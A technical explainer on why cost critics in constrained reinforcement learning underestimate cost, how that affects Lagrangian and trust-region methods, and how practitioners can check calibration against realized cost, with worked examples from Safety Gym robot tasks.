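# Detecting and correcting cost-critic miscalibration in constrained reinforcement learning

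## What a cost critic does in constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate signal, called a cost, and the agent tries to get the highest total reward it can while keeping its total cost under a limit. The cost might measure wear on a robot or time spent somewhere dangerous.

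A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right size of penalty is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle wider than its safe area. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to collect any reward with a weight of 5. With a constraint, the designer states the limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

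A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm needs an estimate of how much cost its current behaviour leads to. Much of this information comes from a cost critic, a learned function that predicts future cost. If the critic's predictions are too low, the agent can exceed its cost limit while the training signal still indicates safe behaviour.

### The constrained problem and a running example

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$, a cost $c_t$ and a next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces an expected total reward and an expected total cost, the reward return and the cost return:

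$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The problem is to maximize $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the budget. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough here.

The running example comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019 with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A small robot steers across a floor towards a goal, and a new goal appears each time it arrives. The robot can drive through the circular hazards on the floor, and the shortest route often crosses one, but every step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost. The layout changes at random between episodes. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps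 and has a cost budget of 25, so the robot may spend up to 2.5 percent of its steps in hazards.

A constraint on expected cost limits only the average across episodes. It treats 24 episodes with no hazard steps and one with 625 the same as 25 episodes with 25 hazard steps each, because both average 25 per episode.

Ray and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ for the constraint, so the budget is a count of steps, but critics usually discount future costs. If the robot enters hazards at a constant rate of 0.025 per step, its undiscounted cost over an episode is 25, while its discounted cost from the start with $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 2.5. Comparing the discounted cost with a budget of 25 would mix units and make almost any policy look safe. The worked examples below use undiscounted costs per episode unless they give a discount factor.

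### What the critic learns

For a policy $\pi$, the true cost value of an action is the cost that the agent should expect if it takes that action now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The cost critic $\hat Q_c$ is a neural network that approximates this function. Some algorithms learn a state-only version, $\hat V_c(s)$, which averages over the policy's actions. The difference $A_c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)$, called the cost advantage, is how much more an action costs than the policy's actions do on average in that state.

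The network rarely trains on complete episodes alone. The true values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, by which the cost of an action equals the immediate cost plus the discounted cost of whatever follows. Training turns that condition into a target,

$$y = c + \gamma\, \hat Q_c(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s'),$$

and moves $\hat Q_c(s,a)$ towards $y$. Say the robot takes a step inside a hazard, so $c = 1$, and the critic predicts 3.0 for the next state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 3.0 = 3.97$. If the current prediction is 3.2, training pushes it up.

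Building a target from the critic's own prediction for the next step is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from single steps, but any error in that prediction carries into the target. If the true value at the next step were 4.0, the target would be 0.99 too low, and training on it would pass the error to the estimate for the preceding state. The next section describes several mechanisms that turn such errors into a steady underestimate.

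The reward has its own critic, $\hat Q_r$, trained in the same way. Some earlier Lagrangian methods instead trained a single critic on the penalized reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, kept the two critics separate because the penalty weight may change rapidly, and a single critic would have to keep adjusting to the changes. Separate critics also make calibration easy to check, because the cost critic's output can be compared directly with the realized cost.

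### One round of updates

Most constrained algorithms handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, an adjustable weight on cost. They look for a policy and a multiplier that solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The bracketed expression is the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. Training alternates between two steps. The policy update holds $\lambda$ fixed and shifts probability towards actions with a high value of $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$. The dual update holds the policy fixed and moves the multiplier:

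$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ a small learning rate. The multiplier rises while the policy overspends and falls while it underspends.

Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, and the robot can drive through it or go around. The multiplier starts at 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.02, and the latest batch of episodes had an average cost of 40. The dual update raises the multiplier to $0.4 + 0.02 \times (40 - 25) = 0.7$. With accurate critics, the two actions compare as follows.

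| Action | Reward value | Cost value | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 10 | 6 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Go around | 8 | 2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

The shortcut had the higher score before the dual update, but the detour has the higher score after it. The ranking switches at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the penalty on the shortcut's 4 extra units of cost equals its 2 extra units of reward. A real policy shifts gradually because each update changes its action probabilities only a little. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy gradient by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not produce oversized steps. This division doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

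If the next batch averages a cost of 20, the multiplier falls to 0.6 and the detour keeps its lead.

### Slope and level

The cost critic can enter this loop in two places, and errors do different damage in each.

The policy update depends only on the cost critic's slope, which is how its predictions differ between actions in the same state. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the algorithm differentiates the critic with respect to the action and moves the policy along $\nabla_a \hat Q_r - \lambda \nabla_a \hat Q_c$. When the algorithm uses advantages, it raises the probability of actions for which $A_r - \lambda A_c$ is positive. Adding 10 to every cost prediction changes neither calculation, provided that the advantages subtract a baseline with the same error.

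A cost critic's level is the overall size of its predictions, for instance their average over the states that the policy visits. The level matters when an algorithm uses the critic's output as its estimate of $J_c$ in the dual update. Stooke and colleagues instead update the multiplier using costs sampled from actual episodes. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) use the critic's estimate in both the policy update and the dual update, and they describe it as the bond that connects the two.

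If the robot's episodes really cost 40 but the critic's level implies 22, the dual update gives $0.4 + 0.02 \times (22 - 25) = 0.34$. The multiplier falls to 0.34 when it should have risen to 0.7, so the shortcut keeps the higher score and the agent continues through the hazards. A smaller error can also reverse the direction of the update. If the realized cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, the robot is over budget but the multiplier still falls.

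A reward critic has no such threshold, so overrating every action by 50 changes neither the ranking of actions nor the policy. Wu and colleagues note that reward estimates far from the truth can still improve the policy as long as they keep the actions in the right order, while the dual update has to compare a cost estimate with an absolute number. They also consider the limiting case in which the multiplier is fully optimized for a fixed estimate. The best multiplier is then infinite if the estimate is above the budget and zero if it is below, so a slight error near the budget can send it to the opposite extreme.

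Getting the order of reward values right is not quite enough for the reward critic in a constrained problem, though. Doubling both reward values in the table keeps their order but moves the switching point from $\lambda = 0.5$ to $\lambda = 1$, since the policy trades reward differences against cost differences. The multiplier can compensate for that kind of error because it keeps rising until realized cost comes down. Stooke and colleagues similarly observe that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged and scales the optimal multiplier by the same constant. Errors in a cost estimate have no comparable correction when that estimate is the input to the dual update.

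How far over budget would such an agent end up? Suppose that the critic's level is off by a constant amount $b$, and that training settles at a positive multiplier. The multiplier stops moving only when the predicted cost equals the budget, so $J_c + b = d$, and the realized cost is

$$J_c = d - b.$$

With $b = -18$, the robot settles at 43 hazard steps per episode, but the estimate used to update the multiplier is exactly 25. More training doesn't help, because that estimate satisfies the constraint.

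Updating the multiplier from sampled costs removes this failure, but errors in the critic's slope still affect the policy. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 2.5 for driving through when the true cost is 6, and is right about the detour. The predicted saving from the detour shrinks from 4 to 0.5, and the multiplier has to reach 4 before the detour wins. Sampled costs will eventually push it that high, but it then weighs cost eight times as heavily as it should, even where the critic is accurate, and the robot gives up reward unnecessarily. If the critic predicts 1.5 for driving through, less than for the detour, no multiplier is high enough, because each increase makes driving through more attractive.

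### The baseline algorithms

Whether an algorithm can reuse old data strongly affects its critic. An on-policy algorithm learns only from data that the current policy has just produced, and discards the data after the update. An off-policy algorithm also learns from stored transitions from earlier policies, so it needs fewer new ones. Ray and colleagues trained their on-policy agents for 10 million steps on tasks with the simple robot, whereas Wu and colleagues ran off-policy agents on one of those tasks, PointButton2, for 200,000. However, an off-policy critic has to predict the cost of the current policy from data that came in large part from earlier policies.

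Three algorithms recur as points of comparison:

- PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization, an on-policy method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.
- CPO, or Constrained Policy Optimization, is an on-policy method from Achiam and colleagues that works out a fresh multiplier at every update and limits how far the policy may move.
- SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

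CPO shows that slope and level can come from different sources within a single formula. It accepts a new policy $\pi$ only if

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d,$$

where the expectation runs over states that the old policy $\pi_k$ visits and actions that the new one takes. The algorithm estimates the first term, the level, from sampled episodes; the second term is the predicted change, and it depends on the cost advantage. If sampled cost is 22 and the predicted change is 2, the new policy passes with 24. Should the true change be 6, the next batch of episodes will come in at 28. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a newer method, presents a closely related constraint as the common basis of Lagrangian and trust-region algorithms, trust-region being the name for methods like CPO that bound each policy step.

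Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on how far one such update can exceed the budget, but the proof assumes the true advantage function is known, so it does not account for critic error. The bound is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step limit of 0.01 and a largest expected advantage of 0.1, it allows an excess of about 140 in discounted cost, although an agent that was in a hazard at every step could accumulate only 100.

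Published tests have ranked the methods differently. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept to its limit better than a Lagrangian baseline. Ray and colleagues found the reverse across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. The average violation at the end of training was 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.593 for CPO, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. They attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors but did not separate the critic's share from the rest. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that Achiam and colleagues used to tighten the constraint, and they used three random seeds per task, so the results are better evidence about these implementations than about the two methods in general.

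### The sign of the error

Bias here means predicted cost minus mean realized cost, both on the same scale. The robot whose critic implies 22 when its episodes cost 40 has a bias of −18. Wu and colleagues plot their critics' errors in the same direction, so values below zero mean underestimation. A positive bias errs on the side of safety but can reduce reward. If the critic's level drives the multiplier and the bias stays at +5, the robot settles at 20 hazard steps per episode and forgoes whatever reward it could have earned with the other 5 allowed steps.

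## Why cost critics come to predict too little cost

Researchers who compared cost critics' predictions with realized costs have found negative bias in both on-policy and off-policy algorithms. Averaging predictions over many states would largely cancel errors that were as often positive as negative, but it does not remove a consistent bias. Four mechanisms can produce this bias: the policy favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, stored data come from earlier policies, costs may be too rare to learn from quickly, and the critic lags behind when the policy changes. Some of these effects fade as training settles and others persist, which helps to tell them apart.

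### Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that the critic's estimate for each action in a state is the true cost value plus a random error that averages zero, $\hat Q_c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \epsilon_a$. Let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate in that state cannot be higher than the estimate for $a^*$:

$$\min_a \hat Q_c(s,a) \le Q_c(s,a^*) + \epsilon_{a^*}.$$

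Averaging both sides over the errors removes $\epsilon_{a^*}$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q_c(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

Each action's cost estimate is right on average, but the lowest estimate tends to be too low because a negative error makes an action more likely to have the lowest estimate. The lowest estimate is right on average only if errors never push another action's estimate below that of $a^*$, the action with the lowest true cost.

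Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the opposite bias, overestimating reward, in Q-learning, which builds its targets from the highest-valued action in the next state. The highest of several noisy reward estimates tends to be too high, and they derived conditions under which this overestimation can make learning fail.

If four routes past a hazard have the same true cost, and the estimates of that cost have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 0.1, the lowest estimate is too low by 0.103 on average. The average error is 0.056 with two routes and 0.154 with ten. This bias depends on the routes having similar true costs. In the earlier example, driving through the hazard cost 6 and going around cost 2, so errors of 0.1 would practically never change the order and the bias would be close to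 zero.

Bootstrapping can turn this small error into a large one. Suppose that every target takes the lowest of four such estimates and that fresh noise enters at each backup, meaning each time the critic passes a value from one state to the preceding one. If the critic's bias is $b$ before a backup, it is $\gamma(b - 0.103)$ afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no bias at the start, the bias reaches about −6.5 after 100 backups and settles at

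$$b = -\frac{0.99 \times 0.103}{1 - 0.99} \approx -10.2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.975$, the bias would settle at −4.0. These numbers are an extreme case. The robot's discounted cost at its budget is only about 2.5, so a bias of −10.2 would make the predicted cost negative. Not every real state has four equally costly actions, and a real critic's errors persist from one backup to the next, so new data can correct them.

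Most deep constrained algorithms never compute this minimum because they are actor-critic methods. A separate policy network (the actor) learns from the critic, and the critic's target uses an action sampled from the policy. The selection happens when the policy update shifts probability towards actions with low predicted cost. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that reward overestimation and error accumulation through bootstrapping also occur in this setting.

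Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, carry the argument over to costs. Imagine two small updates that start from the same policy and aim only to reduce cost. One follows the estimated cost and produces $\hat\pi$, while the other follows the true cost and produces $\pi$. Writing $\hat Q_c(\pi)$ for the average estimate under $\pi$, and likewise for the other terms, the argument is a chain of three inequalities:

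$$\hat Q_c(\hat\pi) \ \le\ \hat Q_c(\pi) \ \le\ Q_c(\pi) \ \le\ Q_c(\hat\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because the update to $\hat\pi$ lowers the estimated cost more than the update to $\pi$ does. The third holds because the update to $\pi$ lowers the true cost more. The second is an assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of $\pi$ on average. Under this assumption, the critic cannot overestimate the cost of the policy the agent actually adopts, and will usually underestimate it. This conclusion does not follow if the critic's estimates start well above the true cost.

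After the update, the policy tends to avoid actions whose cost the critic overestimates, so these errors rarely enter the targets for earlier states. The policy takes underestimated actions more often, which spreads their low values into those targets. But taking these actions also produces real cost data that push the predictions back up, so an online agent has some protection against its own selection errors.

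This pull acts on the policy only while $\lambda$ is positive, because the policy update weights predicted cost by $\lambda$. Suppose that four actions tie in both true reward and true cost, and that the reward and cost critics have independent errors of standard deviation 0.1. The action with the highest score $\hat Q_r - \lambda \hat Q_c$ then has a cost estimate that is too low by an average of

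$$0.103 \times \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}.$$

This value is zero at $\lambda = 0$, 0.010 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.046 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and it approaches 0.103 only when the multiplier is large. If the critic's predictions are also used to update the multiplier, low predictions reduce $\lambda$ and so weaken the effect that helped make them low. The agent may still be over budget, but other causes must then maintain the bias.

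### Data from earlier policies

An off-policy critic trains on random samples from a replay buffer, its store of past transitions. The buffer contains few examples of the current policy's newest behaviour, so the critic's errors are largest there. Wu and colleagues argue that this distribution shift worsens the minimization bias by increasing the noise. In the four-route example, tripling the standard deviation to 0.3 also triples the average shortfall, to 0.309 per backup.

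Old data can distort the estimate of the current policy's average cost value even if the critic is perfect. Suppose that three quarters of the states in the replay buffer have a true cost value of 1 and the rest have a value of 5, so the buffer average is 2. If the current policy takes a shortcut near the hazards and spends half its time in the costly states, its own average is 3, and an estimate from the buffer is too low by 1. Wu and colleagues' algorithm can make this error because it averages predictions over states and actions from the replay buffer when it updates the multiplier.

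Mismatched data can also make the critic overestimate cost. This happens when earlier policies visited costly states more often than the current one does, so the buffer contains too many of those states. The critic underestimates cost when the policy moves towards costlier states, or towards actions whose predicted costs are too low for lack of data.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it cannot correct an underestimated cost by trying the action and observing the result. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies the mismatch between the learned policy and the dataset as one of the two main difficulties in this setting. Its method keeps the learned policy close to the one that produced the data.

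### Rare costs

Suppose costs occur at one step in 1,000, much less often than the running example's budget allows. A random batch of 256 transitions then has a 77 percent chance of containing no costs. Every immediate cost in such a batch is zero, so the critic can learn about costs only from its own predictions for later states.

When costs are rare, a critic trained on little data typically predicts too little cost, even when the average estimate across datasets is right. Suppose that 1 in 100 trips through a narrow gap leaves the robot stuck in a hazard at a cost of 100, so the true expected cost of a trip is 1. After 50 trips, there is a 61 percent chance that the robot has never got stuck, and a critic that fits this record will predict zero. In the remaining cases, the record averages at least 2 per trip and the critic predicts too much. Rarity alone does not bias the average, because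 the few batches that contain a cost raise predictions strongly, and with enough data this offsets the many batches that lower them.

The agent's choices then make the imbalance worse. A robot that has already got stuck in the gap predicts a high cost there and goes around it, while a robot that has never got stuck keeps driving through. As a result, most of the robots that still use the gap have critics that underestimate its cost.

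Single-step bootstrapping also makes the critic slower to learn about rare costs. If a hazard lies 50 steps ahead, its cost has to pass through the predictions for the states in between before it affects the prediction for the robot's current state. Until then, that prediction is probably too low, because a new network usually outputs values near zero and the costs in these tasks are never negative. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that random starting values are likely to be below the true cost where that cost is high.

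Wu and colleagues report a result that fits this account. Their method deliberately raises the cost estimate. Early in training, the raised estimate exceeded the true cost on Hopper, where the cost is the robot's speed and the critic gets a signal at every step, but not on PointButton2, a Safety Gym task with sparse costs. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs.

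### A critic that trails the policy

A critic with no noise and plentiful data can still be wrong because the quantity that it estimates keeps changing. Each policy update changes the true cost, and the critic then has to move towards the new value. Let $g_k$ be the amount by which the critic's prediction falls short of realized cost at update $k$. If the critic closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap and realized cost then rises by $r$, the new gap is

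$$g_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,g_k + r.$$

The gap stops growing when each update to the critic closes it by as much as the cost rises, which happens at $g = r/\eta$. Suppose the robot is learning to take faster routes, and its cost rises by 0.05 hazard steps per episode at each update. If the critic closes 2 percent of the gap each time, its prediction ends up $0.05/0.02 = 2.5$ hazard steps per episode too low. Starting from zero, the gap reaches 87 percent of that after 100 updates.

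In this example, the critic implies a cost of only 22.5 when the realized cost passes the budget of 25. The critic reaches 25 only after another 50 updates, when the realized cost is 27.5. If the multiplier depends on the critic's level, the multiplier keeps falling during those 50 updates, although the robot is already over budget.

The same lag makes the critic predict too much cost when costs fall. Once a rising multiplier reduces the robot's cost by 0.05 per update, the critic's predictions will end up 2.5 too high. The bias from lag disappears once costs have been steady for long enough, so a critic that predicts too little while costs rise, fall, and hold steady must have some other problem as well.

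The fraction $\eta$ is a fraction of the gap between the prediction and the true cost, which can be much larger than the gap between the prediction and its training target. Suppose all the critic's predictions are too low by the same amount $g$. A one-step target is then too low by $\gamma g$, so the prediction is only $(1-\gamma)g$ below its target. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving 2 percent of the way to the target closes 0.02 percent of the true gap. Many off-policy algorithms slow this further by taking the bootstrapped prediction from a target network, a copy of the critic that follows the original gradually. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) moves this copy only 0.5 percent of the way to the critic at each update.

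The usual remedy is to make the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. If the speeds differ enough, the critic nearly catches up with the policy before the policy changes much, and the policy nearly adapts to the multiplier before the multiplier changes. If the policy learns faster than the critic, $r$ is large relative to $\eta$ and the lag grows. If the multiplier depends on the critic's predictions and changes faster than the critic, it responds to outdated cost estimates.

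Two lines of work support parts of this ordering. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2018 method by Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor that runs its updates on several timescales has guarantees of local convergence. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend delaying policy updates to reduce the error in each one, and the delay gives the critic more time to learn.

The learning rates in published experiments do not always appear to follow the order:

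| Experiments | Cost critic | Policy | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | not compared here |
| Gao and colleagues, PID Lagrangian | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.035 |
| Li and colleagues, navigation tasks | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

The second and third rows give the multiplier the highest rate of the three, but it may not change fastest, because the rates multiply different things. The multiplier's rate applies to an excess in units of cost, while the critic's applies to gradients over thousands of network weights. The three components may also receive different numbers of updates from the same data. A practitioner can check the order by recording how much the predictions, the action probabilities and the multiplier each change over the same stretch of training.

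Extra training on each batch of data does not necessarily help. When Wu and colleagues ran three existing off-policy methods with 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step on Hopper and PointButton2, more updates improved reward but not constraint satisfaction. One possible reason is that neither $r$ nor $\eta$ in the lag formula changes if the policy and critic both receive more updates. Extra updates reduce the critic's lag only if the critic receives more of them than the policy does.

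### Published measurements

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian on PointButton2, where a robot has to press the correct button while avoiding obstacles, and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit. They compared the critic's estimates during training with the current policy's average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost on both tasks, and the agent often exceeded its budget. They show the errors only as curves, so we can read their size only approximately. Hopper incurs a cost at every step, so rare costs can't explain the underestimation there.

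Gao and colleagues found underestimation in two on-policy algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. The second, from Stooke and colleagues, has a multiplier that responds to the size and trend of the excess cost as well as its running total. Gao and colleagues estimated true values from 1,000 episodes of the current policy and describe the bias as consistent and significant across environments. These errors, too, appear only as plotted curves.

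Li and colleagues measured bias in cost estimates on five navigation tasks with sparse costs, using ten random seeds, 400-step episodes and a cost budget of 10. They compared several off-policy methods, each with some way of making cost estimates more cautious, but the critics still underestimated cost early in training. Later, the bias of Li and colleagues' own method approached zero, while the other methods became too cautious or remained unstable.

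Rare costs and near-zero starting values would produce an early bias that later disappears. Minimization is a less likely source of the early bias, because Li and colleagues start the multiplier $\lambda$ at 0.001 on these tasks, which makes its pull negligible. Their method also adds a separate penalty on cost, but with so small a multiplier, the penalty is active only when the estimated cost is almost at the limit or above it. A critic that predicts far too little cost keeps the pull from $\lambda$ negligible and the penalty inactive.

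These studies show that cost underestimation occurs in several algorithms and under different kinds of cost signal. Its typical size is still unclear because the studies used different tasks, cost scales and discount factors. The discount factor was 0.99 for Wu and Gao and 0.975 for Li's navigation tasks.

### Why on-policy critics need another explanation

Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to minimization. They introduce it with a form of Q-learning whose target takes the lowest predicted cost over the next actions, but the standard cost update later in their paper uses the policy's next action instead, as CPO and PID Lagrangian do. Without the minimum, zero-mean errors in the target stay zero-mean, so the calculation that compounds a shortfall of 0.103 into one of 10.2 does not apply directly to this update.

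Selection can still have an indirect effect. A policy update will favour actions whose cost advantage the critic has underestimated by chance. But when the agent runs the new policy, the next batch of episodes contains the true cost of those actions. The error should last about as long as the critic takes to learn from that batch, so the explanation is again lag.

Lag and near-zero starting values could explain much of an early negative bias, even if no minimum is taken. In a task with a speed limit, a robot that cannot yet walk moves too slowly to break the limit. Li and colleagues report that none of the baseline policies for a simulated humanoid learned to move fast enough to incur much cost. When a robot does learn to run, its cost rises from near zero, and a critic that starts near zero and lags behind the policy will predict too little cost throughout the rise.

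Ordinary lag cannot explain a bias that remains strongly negative after costs have levelled off, and the effect of starting values should have faded by then too. Other possible causes include a network that cannot represent the cost function well and a difference in scale between predicted and realized costs. Gao and colleagues, for instance, normalize costs during training, so a comparison like theirs requires putting both back on the same scale before subtracting.

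Gao and colleagues trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, adapting a method Fujimoto and colleagues use to counter overestimation of reward. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation in PID Lagrangian but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks, since taking the higher prediction helps little when both are wrong in the same way. Lag would produce much the same result, because if both critics start near zero and trail by 2.5, the higher prediction also trails by about 2.5.

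### Whether underestimation causes the violations

Li and colleagues observe that early underestimation coincides with violations in both training and testing. They conclude that biased cost estimates, rather than exploration, are the main bottleneck on sparse-cost tasks. Their evidence against exploration as the cause is fairly good, because changing the exploration strategy made little difference on the navigation tasks. But this does not confirm that biased estimates are the cause. Early in training, the policy has not yet learned to avoid hazards and the critic has not yet learned to predict them, so violations and underestimation would occur together even if neither caused the other.

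Interventions provide better evidence than timing. Wu and colleagues removed only the deliberate upward margin from their method's cost estimates. Violations increased considerably, and on two of the three tasks the agent never settled on a policy within the budget. This shows that the margin improves safety, but not that underestimation was the original problem, because a margin works like a lower budget and would reduce cost even with a perfectly calibrated critic.

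Gao and colleagues add an artificial cost near states where the agent previously incurred a real one. This brought the bias close to zero and reduced violations. The added cost also tightens the constraint, so violations could have fallen because of the smaller bias or the tighter constraint. When they replaced the added cost with a fixed constant, violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3, so raising the cost estimate further did not reliably make the agent safer.

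For CPO and PID Lagrangian, the measurement also does not establish that underestimation causes violations. Both algorithms take the level of cost from sampled episodes, so the harmful error would be in the critic's slope. Gao and colleagues measured the difference between predicted and true cost values, which does not show whether the critic ranks actions wrongly.

A more direct test would add a known error to an accurate critic and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. If the algorithm updates the multiplier from the critic's predictions, a uniform error of −5 should raise realized cost by 5, by the relation $J_c = d - b$. The same error should change almost nothing if the algorithm uses sampled costs for that update. None of the three teams reports this experiment.

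## Comparing predicted with realized cost at one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy and critics at one point in training. Because both are frozen, the critic's average prediction and the policy's expected cost are fixed, and a practitioner can measure the difference between them, which is the critic's bias. It makes sense to check the predictions alone first, since some may be impossible under any policy. Measuring the bias requires fresh episodes. The main difficulty is making the predicted and realized costs comparable, because a mismatch in units, states or policy produces a gap that looks exactly like critic error.

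### Predictions outside the possible range

If every step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the true cost value of any action under any policy satisfies

$$0 \le Q_c^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each hazard step costs 1, so the discounted cost must lie between 0 and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, or between 0 and 40 with the discount factor of 0.975 that Li and colleagues used for navigation. Any prediction outside the range is wrong. Logging each cost critic's lowest and highest outputs on the existing training batches is enough to detect such predictions.

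Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, report a failure that this check would have caught. In their SAC-Lagrangian baseline, which had no floor at zero, the cost critic's predictions fell to about −800 when the possible range was 0 to 100, and the run's reward collapsed. They describe the case in one appendix sentence, with no task name or curve, so we can't tell from it how often the failure happens.

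They attribute this to the policy minimizing $\lambda \hat Q_c$, which has no lower bound. A network that has learned costs near zero will predict slightly negative costs for some actions, especially those with little data. The policy then favours these actions, and bootstrapping carries their negative values to earlier states.

Bootstrapping alone would not take the critic's prediction to −800, because discounting shrinks the error by 1 percent at each backup and real costs push the predictions up. The error grows only if the policy keeps moving to actions with even lower predictions. If at each backup the policy reaches an action whose prediction is 2 percent further below zero than the value the critic has just learned, the error is multiplied by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$ each time. At that rate, −1 becomes −800 after about 685 backups. The error would grow with any gap above about 1.01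 percent.

The multiplier did not protect this baseline from the falling cost predictions, because Simsir and colleagues updated it from realized episode costs instead. $\lambda$ could therefore stay high while the predictions fell. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a prediction of −800 adds 400 to an action's score. Predictions that have diverged this far probably also differ widely between actions, and those differences can outweigh the reward, which would explain the collapse.

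Simsir and colleagues clipped the cost critic's predictions at a floor of zero in their SAC-Lagrangian runs. When they ran Wu and colleagues' method on the same ten tasks, they listed a floor for only two, HalfCheetah and Hopper. A floor stops predictions from falling without limit, but it does not calibrate the critic, since a critic that predicts zero everywhere also stays within the allowed range. Clipping can also hide this fall, so the log should record the raw output before clipping and the share of predictions at the floor.

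A stricter check needs only the stored costs. Future costs cannot be negative, so the cost value of an action is at least its immediate cost. If the state and action determine whether a step incurs the hazard cost of 1, the critic should predict at least 1 for every stored hazard step. An average prediction of 0.6 on those steps means the critic underestimates their cost values by at least 0.4 on average. The check works even on data from old policies, because the immediate cost does not depend on what the policy does later. It is weaker where chance affects the cost, because the expected immediate cost of a stored hazard step can then be below 1.

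### The rollout check

A critic can pass both checks and still be badly biased. The direct measurement goes as follows:

1. Save the policy, every cost critic and any running statistics that rescale observations or costs, and stop all updates.
2. Run fresh episodes from the environment's usual starting conditions, choosing actions the way the critic's training target does.
3. Record the state, action and cost at every step, and whether the episode ended naturally or reached its time limit.
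4. Work backwards through each episode to get the realized discounted cost from every step, $G_t = c_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$.
5. Subtract $G_t$ from the prediction $\hat Q_c(s_t, a_t)$, or from $\hat V_c(s_t)$ for a state-only critic, and average the differences.

Suppose an episode's last five steps cost 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the episode really ends there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the realized discounted costs $G_t$ from those steps are 1.95, 1.97, 1.99, 1 and 0. If the critic predicts 1.50 at the first of them, the difference is −0.45. A single difference means little because $G_t$ is one random outcome, while the critic is supposed to predict the mean. Averaging the differences over many episodes cancels the noise and leaves the bias. Steps from the same episode share much of their noise, so the number of episodes matters more than the number of steps. The next section covers how many episodes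 are enough.

To compare predicted with realized cost, Wu and colleagues used 100 episodes and Gao and colleagues used 1,000. Li and colleagues took realized costs from evaluation trajectories. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) applied the same idea to reward critics, with ten evaluation episodes every 1,000 environment steps.

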